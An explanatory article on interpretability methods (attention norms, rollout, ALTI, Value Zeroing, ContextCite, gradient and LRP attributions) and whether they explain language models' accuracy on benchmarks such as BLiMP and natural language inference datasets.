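# Explanations of language model internals and performance on NLP benchmarks

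## What would it mean to explain a benchmark score by a model's internals?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies such programs, compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Researchers in a neighbouring field, interpretability, study what happens between input and output. They compute numbers from a model's weights and intermediate results, here called internal measures, and often use them to explain how well the model performs. Whether these measures do explain accuracy depends a good deal on what "explain" means, and defining it requires some knowledge of how a transformer produces an answer and how a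 benchmark scores it.

### From a sentence to a probability

Software first splits the sentence "The sisters who met Cheryl bake." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats each word and the full stop as one token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a sentence as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. So after "Cheryl", the model has to give every token in its vocabulary, including "bake" and "bakes", a probability of coming next.

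The model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 36 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

In each layer, attention heads first combine vectors from different tokens. For "Cheryl", a head computes one vector from that token's hidden state and compares it with a vector from each token up to that point. A function called softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then forms a weighted sum of the tokens' transformed vectors and adds it to the hidden state of "Cheryl". After that, a feed-forward block transforms each token's hidden state separately.

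The verb must agree with the plural "sisters", but the singular "Cheryl" stands right before it. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, so only attention can carry the information that the subject is plural to the position of "Cheryl". Researchers call this flow of information between tokens context mixing. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of "Cheryl" by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

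Attention heads and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the hidden state, so the final vector is the original embedding plus all of those outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full sum. This additive form lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed, or remove one and see what changes.

### From probabilities to accuracy

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, turns such probabilities into a score. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Each is a minimal pair, meaning two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right when it assigns a higher probability to the full grammatical sentence than to the full ungrammatical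 one, and random guessing scores 50%.

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which makes an item easy to work through by hand. The numbers below are invented.

| Sentence | "The sisters who met Cheryl" | Verb | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … bake. | −30.0 | −11.0 | −2.6 | −43.6 |
| … bakes. | −30.0 | −11.8 | −2.2 | −44.0 |

The grammatical sentence scores 0.4 higher, which makes it about one and a half times as probable, and the item is correct. It would be just as correct with a margin of 10. Suppose the full stop after "bakes" had scored −1.6. The ungrammatical total would rise to −43.4 and the item would be wrong, although the model's relative probabilities for the two verbs had not changed. Something similar happened when Warstadt and colleagues also scored models on the critical word alone, and Transformer-XL did much better on agreement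 than it had on whole sentences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses another rule, log-probability per token, which can change which sentence scores higher when one splits into more tokens than the other.

Comparing sentences within pairs is useful because a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as how well formed it is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues model a sentence as a message plus a possible slip in expressing it. Let ε be the small chance of a slip and K the number of slips available. If both sentences express the same message m, the good one has probability of roughly P(m)(1 − ε) and the bad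 one roughly P(m) · ε(1 − ε)/K. Their ratio is K/ε, which does not depend on P(m). Hu and colleagues tested predictions from this framework on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, and they held.

According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with implausible meanings and little structural diversity. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged occasional odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. This answers the complaint about meaning but not the one about structure, because a model might handle a thousand sentences from one template with a trick specific to that template.

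Human agreement with BLiMP's labels sets the ceiling for model scores. A majority vote of 20 people agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. In 2019, GPT-2 averaged 81.5%, and a simple model built on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2%. GPT-2's accuracy varied widely by type of grammar rule. It scored 99.6% on pronouns like "themselves" but 70.6% on the rules that block certain questions.

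### Why accuracy may not be enough

Warstadt and colleagues themselves warned against reading a good score as human-like knowledge. One of their cases concerns gaps, where a verb's object is missing. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "what" stands in for the thing found, but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not. The 2019 models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it contained a gap it should not have had. A model that had learned how "what" and the gap go together should succeed in both cases.

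McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give a larger demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, MNLI, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on sentences with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to the summary in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), on a broader group of such sentences the more successful copies used syntactic features, while the others used something close to a bag of words,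 which ignores word order.

The result is striking, but it supports looking inside models slightly less than it seems to. McCoy and colleagues found the difference with a second test set, without examining any model's internals, so a harder benchmark would have been enough to reveal it.

Two programs can work differently inside in ways that no benchmark could detect. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table with a shared rule, both of which add numbers modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p). They give identical predictions on every input but respond differently to being altered. With p = 5 there are 25 possible sums, each with a probability distribution over five answers, which has four free numbers. The lookup table allows all 100 of these numbers to change independently. The shared rule allows only four independent changes, because any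 change to it carries over to every sum. Editing or retraining the programs may therefore reveal a difference that running them cannot.

Barez and colleagues also warn that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score, and that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top.

### Tools and standards

Researchers often use probes and ablation to study a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses it. Ablation goes further by intervening on the model. Researchers remove a component's output or overwrite it, for example with zeros or its average over other inputs, and observe how the model's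 behaviour changes. This risks putting the model in a state that no real sentence would produce.

An explanation from any of these tools can be good in two different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a heat map of our sentence highlights "sisters" when the model favours "bake". The map matches the grammar, so people would find it convincing. But the model might favour "bake" merely because it is the more common word, in which case the map is plausible but unfaithful.

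An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, though the highlights would reveal nothing about its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree.

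Testing for faithfulness is hard, partly because the tests rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't endorse this assumption, and Lžičař's two adders are a counterexample to it.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also start from the observation that two models can behave identically through very different mechanisms. They argue that interpretation could become a form of evaluation in its own right if interpretations are falsifiable by targeted tests, reproducible across runs and kinds of input, and able to predict where a model will fail.

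Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model with a neuron that becomes active when the Spanish output is masculine. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men who aren't doctors, can distinguish the two explanations. They rate four families of methods against the three conditions, and no family meets all three. Attention weights fail all three, while probing meets reproducibility and gets a "maybe" for the other two. The conditions are hard to dispute, but the ratings are judgements from a position paper that no experiment tested.

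### Four things "this explains performance" can mean

The claim that "X explains performance" is too vague to falsify. It may mean that models with more of X score higher, that a given model tends to get an item right when X is high on that item, that removing X lowers the score, or that X predicts the score on new inputs.

These can easily differ. Let X be the attention weight on the subject when the model predicts the verb, and suppose we test three invented models on 100 items each.

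| Model | Items with high X | Correct when X is high | Correct when X is low | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 58% |
| B | 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 75% |
| C | 80 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 87% |

Models with more X score higher, yet each model makes more mistakes on the items where X is high. This may be because the weight on the subject rises mainly when a distracting noun like "Cheryl" comes between the subject and the verb, and those items are harder. (GPT-2 did 22 points worse on BLiMP's agreement items when such a noun was present.) This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a human example. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, yet any one person who speeds up makes more errors.

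Removing a component and measuring the change in score may not show whether the component explains the score. Removing the token embeddings makes any model's score collapse, but every model has embeddings, so they cannot explain why one model scores higher than another. Ferrando and colleagues note that a model can lose a sizeable fraction of its attention heads with little harm, and that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. A head could therefore contribute on every item, yet removing it might not change the score.

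The size of a drop in score can understate how necessary a component is. Barez and colleagues measure necessity by the fraction of performance lost without the component. A model that falls from 90% on BLiMP to guessing still scores 50%, so the formula gives a necessity of only 0.44, even though the model has lost the ability entirely.

Forecasting is the most useful of the four in practice, but it doesn't follow from any of the others. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT differed by at most 1.2 points in MNLI accuracy but by as much as 66 points on the swapped sentences. An internal measure could have tracked MNLI accuracy perfectly and still failed to predict the differences on the swapped sentences. A measure can also forecast well without being part of the mechanism. Warstadt and colleagues thought the amount of training data was the main driver of BLiMP scores among the neural models they tested.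 If they were right, any internal quantity that grows with training data would predict the next model's score, even though deleting it might not change that score.

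## How can one measure which parts of the input a model uses?

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain about which words a model draws on, because the model has to compute them anyway. But a weight alone doesn't measure how much a word contributes to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors differ between words. If a head puts a weight of 0.3 on "sisters" just before the model chooses between "bake" and "bakes", "sisters" may have supplied more or less than 30% of what the head passed on. Researchers have also disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

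Some alternatives measure context mixing within a single layer. Others are attributions, which score how much a part of the input affects the final output. Deriving an attribution from context mixing requires assumptions to chain many layers together.

### What attention weights leave out

After the text "The sisters often", the model must again choose between "bake" and "bakes". The example below shows one head's weighted sum at the last position, with invented numbers. The head sums transformed vectors, called value vectors, which have only two coordinates in this example.

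| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Weight × vector | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 |
| sisters | 0.3 | (3, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 |
| often | 0.1 | (−2, 2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 |
| Head output | | | (0.76, 0.2) | 0.79 |

"The" has twice the attention weight of "sisters" but adds almost nothing to the output, because its value vector is close to zero. It ranks first by weight but last by the length of its weighted value vector.

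Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a better measure, the norm (length) of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the transformed value vector. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that on separator tokens the weight and the vector's length had a rank correlation of −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so the heaviest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation, where they are also largest.

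Newer models treat the first token of a text in much the same way, and researchers call this token an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, and it pointed slightly away from them.

That last detail matters because length ignores direction. In the example, the weighted vector for "often" partly opposes the head's output, but its length counts in its favour. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how far each weighted vector reaches along the direction of the output o:

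contribution = α × (‖f(x)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(x))

The contributions add up to one but can be negative. In the example, they are 0.07 for "The", 1.11 for "sisters" and −0.18 for "often".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and checking how much worse the models predicted the text. At every removal rate, predictions worsened most when tokens were ranked by contribution weights, less with norm-based scores, and least with raw attention weights. The researchers left sinks out of this test because removing them hurts the other measures' results most, so the advantage of contribution weights doesn't come merely from accounting for how little content sinks have.

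### Following information through the layers

Each of these scores describes a single layer. By layer 20, the vector at the position of "sisters" already contains information from other tokens, so a head that draws on this vector is drawing on more than the word "sisters".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace the weights back to the input. They average a layer's heads into one matrix W, where each row holds one token's attention weights. Since each layer also adds its input to its output, a token keeps much of its own vector from layer to layer. Rollout represents this by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

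A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and R = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1)

Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, "often" puts attention weights of 0.6 on "The", 0.3 on "sisters" and 0.1 on itself, while "sisters" puts 0.8 on "The" and 0.2 on itself. Mixing averages each token's weights with a weight of 1 on itself, so "often" now draws 0.3 from "The", 0.15 from "sisters" and 0.55 from itself, and "sisters" draws 0.6 from itself. Information from "sisters" can reach "often" in the second layer, which contributes 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or reach it in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.55 × 0.15 ≈ 0.08. The total share for "sisters" is about 0.17.

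The share assigned to "The" rises from 0.30 after one layer to 0.53 after two, mostly because every later token can draw on it. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2. Their tests used models that see the whole input at once.

For one of these tests, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each method's scores with the effect of replacing each input word with an "unknown" token. At the final layer, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But when they compared the scores with gradient scores on a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

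Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and it gives attention and the token's own vector equal weight without justification. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the hidden states change.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced what goes into it. Their method, ALTI, covers the whole attention block: the heads, the addition of the token's own vector, and layer normalisation, which rescales the result. With the rescaling factor held at its observed value, the block's output y for a token is a constant plus one vector T(x) for each input token. ALTI counts an input token as contributing more the closer its vector lies to the output:

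contribution ∝ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T(x)‖)

Length here means Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Some coordinates in these models are extremely large and would dominate the Euclidean length, which squares them.

Applied to only the head output in the table, this formula gives "sisters" 91%, "The" 9% and "often" 0%. ALTI cannot give a negative score, so a token that opposes the output gets the same score as one that has no effect.

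Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà deleted the words that each method ranked highest from short film-review sentences. BERT's probability for its predicted class fell by an average of 0.32 with ALTI, 0.22 with the best gradient method and 0.07 with rollout. Most of ALTI's lead over earlier norm-based scores came from using distance to the output instead of length, since a version with Euclidean distances produced a drop of 0.30, compared with 0.13 for lengths.

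ALTI leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a layer's parameters. It also leaves out the classifier on top of the model, so it produces a single set of scores for a sentence and does not show which words favoured "positive" and which favoured "negative".

### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, took a different approach. Instead of breaking a sum into parts, they interfered with the model and watched what moved. To measure how much "often" draws on "sisters" in a given layer, Value Zeroing sets the value vector of "sisters" to zero in every head while the layer computes its output for "often". The score is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the new output vector and the original one:

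C(i, j) = distance(output for i with j's value vector zeroed, original output for i)

For the head output in the table, zeroing "sisters" gives a distance of 1.35, compared with 0.03 for "often" and 0.0002 for "The". The real method compares outputs at the end of the layer, so its scores also reflect the feed-forward block.

Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged. Deleting the word from the layer's input would change the weights on all the other tokens, so the measurement would apply to a different attention pattern from the one under study.

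The score still covers only one layer at a time, so Mohebbi and colleagues used rollout to combine layers. The score measures how far a vector moved but not whether the movement made "bake" more likely. Computing it is also slow because each token must be zeroed separately.

To test the method, they wanted sentences where they knew in advance which word the model should use. They took five of BLiMP's agreement sets and, in each sentence, put a mask token, which BERT learns to fill in during training, in place of the word that had to agree. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the model chooses between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends only on "pictures", so that is the cue word. They used half of the resulting 4,276 sentences for fine-tuning (further training on the task) and half for testing. They tested BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, before and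 after fine-tuning.

The first test measured what share of each score fell on the cue word. For BERT, raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Norm-based scores did much better, but adding the token's own vector and layer normalisation made it look as if the model hardly used the cue, even though these additions should have made the scores more complete. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing scores did at every layer, and it also did best on the other two models.

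A linguist would hope to see a high score on the cue, so this test mainly shows that Value Zeroing is plausible. Two further tests did not depend on human expectations.

In one test, Mohebbi and colleagues compared the scores with a probe's results. If a layer brings information from a cue word such as "pictures" to the masked position, a probe should more easily predict from that position's hidden state whether the missing word is singular or plural. They measured this by compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without the hidden states divided by the number needed with them. In the fine-tuned BERT, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and Value Zeroing's score for the cue also rose at those layers. Across layers, the rank correlation between compression and Value Zeroing's score was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64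 after. The correlation reached 0.52 and 0.56 for norm-based scores and about 0.1 for raw attention.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because BERT has only 12 layers, so each correlation is based on about a dozen points. Compression also rises steadily with depth, so any score that tends to rise with depth will correlate with compression. Gradient scores fall with depth, and their correlations of −0.77 to −1.00 probably reflect how they change across layers more than whether they find the right words.

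The other test compared the scores, combined across layers, with how much the probability of the correct word fell when an input word was blanked out. Value Zeroing again did best, with correlations of 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. These correlations are low, and they leave most of the variation in how blanking out a word affects BERT's answer unexplained.

Mohebbi and colleagues chose these five sets because models were already good at them. BERT got 96% right before fine-tuning and 99% after. High accuracy is useful for testing a measure because, if the model gets an item right and the cue is the only evidence in the sentence, the model must have used the cue. A low score on the cue then counts against the measure. If the model gets the item wrong, a low score might mean either that the measure missed something or that the model ignored the cue.

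Because of the same choice, the study didn't test the link to accuracy. With 2,138 test sentences, accuracies of 96% and 99% mean only about 86 and 21 mistakes, and the study didn't compare the scores on the sentences with mistakes to the scores on the rest. It shows that a better measure finds more cue use in models that do well, but not whether models that do badly use the cue less.

### Deleting parts of the input

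The blank-out test is itself a way to measure input use, and the most direct one. Leave-one-out erasure removes one part of the input at a time and records the change in the model's output f:

score of part i = f(full input) − f(input without part i)

It treats the model as a black box, so two programs that always give the same outputs get the same scores. This helps if you want to know what the output depends on, but it is a drawback if you want to know how the model works, since Lžičař's two adders would get the same scores.

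Leave-one-out requires running the model once for each part, and it fails when parts duplicate each other. Suppose a document contains two sentences stating that a museum closes on Mondays. A model asked for the closing day answers "Monday" with a probability of 0.9 if the input includes at least one of these sentences and 0.1 if it includes neither. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score zero.

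*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by deleting many parts at once. It starts from a response the model has already generated from some supplied text. It deletes about half of the text's sentences at random and records the probability that the model would still give the same response. It repeats this several dozen times. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's fitted weight as its score.

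In the museum example, the converted values are 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and −2.2 for 0.1. When the first sentence is present, the value is always 2.2. When it is absent, the value is 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half, for an average of zero. A plain linear fit therefore gives each sentence a weight of 2.2, so both now appear important. But the fit also predicts that removing just one of them would lower the value by 2.2, when in fact it would change nothing, because a linear model cannot represent the fact that either sentence is enough on its own.

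ContextCite also penalises non-zero weights, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

A high score means that a sentence led the model to generate a statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues want that sentence to score highly. Many citation systems instead look for passages that support the statement, and would find none in this case.

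### Cheaper substitutes for deletion

Several methods try to estimate the effects of deletion with fewer runs of the model, and the oldest of these use gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding shows how much the output would change if the embedding changed very slightly. The length of the gradient gives one score per token, and a common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

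A very slight change may be a poor guide to a deletion. Imagine an output that equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although setting x to zero would wipe out the output entirely. Integrated gradients handles this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, and multiplying by the distance:

score = (x − baseline) × average gradient along the line

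From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. The method's weakness is that it needs a baseline, and words have no obvious equivalent of zero. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà used a sequence of mask tokens as the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It treats the output score as "relevance" and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the words. The total stays the same at every layer. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, but its results can differ a good deal from those of leave-one-out. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found two causes of the difference, both inside attention.

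The first problem is that scores can depend on the order in which a model multiplies numbers. AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers, splits relevance equally between two numbers that are multiplied together. For example, if a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets half of the relevance, and the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number either way, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. You et al. confirmed the problem with two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

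The second cause is the softmax step that produces the attention weights. AttnLRP approximates this step with a straight line around its current values. When several comparison scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the approximation barely distinguishes the tokens, even though removing one could change the output a lot.

An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the value vectors, which avoids softmax. On BERT and short film-review sentences, its correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52, compared to 0.22 for AttnLRP. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews, however, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts overlap more in meaning. If so, leave-one-out may be less reliable there than the LRP scores it is compared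 with, for the reason the museum example shows.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to attention weights, but they learn from deletions which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ and scores a part of the input by a weighted sum:

score = Σ θ(head) × attention weight that the head puts on this part

The coefficients θ are fitted by deleting random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and adjusting θ until the scores predict the results of the deletions. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run, because the model has already computed the attention weights.

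In one example, the input is an American football report and a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One attention head in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, attended mainly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, and the highest average score went to a seemingly arbitrary token.

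Across question answering and summarisation, AT2 predicted the effects of deletion about as well as a separate ContextCite-style fit for each text, and better than averaged attention or gradients. It also worked on the written reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model. Attention weights evidently contain much information about which parts of the input matter, but one has to learn which heads carry it. Because AT2's coefficients are fitted to deletion effects, it cannot provide independent evidence that deletion is the right standard.

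### How researchers judge the scores

No one has a record of what a model truly used, so researchers test attributions by what they predict. The commonest tests delete the top-ranked parts and see how much the output suffers. One of them, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the probability of the model's prediction, averaged over several amounts of deletion:

comprehensiveness = average of f(x) − f(x without the top k%)

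Comprehensiveness deletes the top k% of tokens, as ranked by the explanation, and measures how much the probability of the model's original prediction falls. A larger fall is better. Sufficiency keeps only the top k% and measures the same fall, so a smaller number is better. For generated text, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues measure the fall in the log-probability of the original response after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences.

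These tests check only whether the right parts are at the top. A stricter test, the linear datamodeling score, checks the scores of all the parts. To compute it, one deletes random sets of sentences, predicts the result of each deletion by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and calculates the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. Suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The predicted result is 4 if the first two are kept, 3 if only the first is kept, and 1 if the last two are kept. If the response has probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in those cases, the order matches and the correlation is 1. Because ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions, a fair test must use deletions that were not used for fitting.

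ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat averaged attention, gradients and leave-one-out on both kinds of test, on two models. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so a score that takes little compute and works on one model may not work on another.

The main worry about deleting words is that the resulting text is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's behaviour on it may reveal little about how it handles the intact text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that masking a token and replacing it can give different results, so scores are comparable only when tokens are removed in the same way.

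Some tests damage the input less severely by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this can favor methods that give higher scores. If one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another scores them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the ranking is the same, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.2, so the first may look better simply because the model sees more text. They fix this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words. With that correction, no method was consistently best when the test was whether the important words were enough by themselves.

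Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights after the deletion, which shows how it would perform without the word. The other keeps the weights from the full text, much as Value Zeroing does, and comes closer to showing what the word contributed when it was present.

The tests can also disagree about which method is best. On short film-review sentences, You and colleagues compared deleting the least important words first with deleting the most important first. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two. AttnLRP had a gap of 0.83, ahead of CP-LRP at 0.79 and leave-one-out at 0.78, even though CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. On full-length reviews, leave-one-out had a gap of 3.14, about half that of either version of LRP, which suggests that measuring each word's effect separately is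 a mediocre way to choose which words to delete together.

How well these methods work also depends on the type of text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which introduced a method of that name, found that gradient, attention and rollout scores for a Llama-3.1 model were all much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. BLiMP's agreement items have only one cue word each, so a method that succeeds on them may not succeed on text like film reviews.

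These tests can be applied whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Comprehensiveness is computed for the class the model predicted, and ContextCite for the response it gave. An attribution can therefore be perfect even when the answer is wrong, which is what one wants when looking for errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested three methods on 60 failures from benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks, masking the top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Both versions of LRP succeeded in all 60 cases, and plain gradients in 58 (96.7%). Success meant only that the model stopped preferring that token, and it could have switched to another wrong one.

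## Does using the relevant words go with answering correctly?

Mohebbi and colleagues found that BERT used the right cue word in sentences that it nearly always completed correctly. But a model can also answer correctly without the words that seem necessary, or attend closely to those words and still answer incorrectly.

### Right answers from half of the question

The best-known examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task on which McCoy and colleagues trained their 100 copies of BERT. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The answer is meant to depend on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than chance.

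Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a separate model on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset whose premises are photo captions, the model got 69.0% of items right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. This approach beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

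Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found a similar result with a simpler classifier, which treats a hypothesis as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MNLI's two test sets. If the classifier guessed among three labels whenever a hypothesis contained no clue, about half of SNLI's hypotheses must have revealed the correct label.

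The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the dataset. They saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same tricks. To contradict the premise, they added a word like "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some". To write a neutral hypothesis, they often added a cause or a purpose, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged this. The example premise in the instructions described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors" while the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

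Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy items, which their classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. They tested three NLI models that saw both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI's main test set. They concluded that these models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop supports that, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard item wrong, so the best model probably used the premise as well. It is also hard to clean the data by deleting the easy items, because deleting the contradictions that contain "no", for example, makes the word a clue to the other two labels.

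On a dataset like this, a perfectly faithful measure could show that a model barely used the premise on items where it was more than 90% accurate. Low use of the premise would therefore not be a reliable sign of wrong answers.

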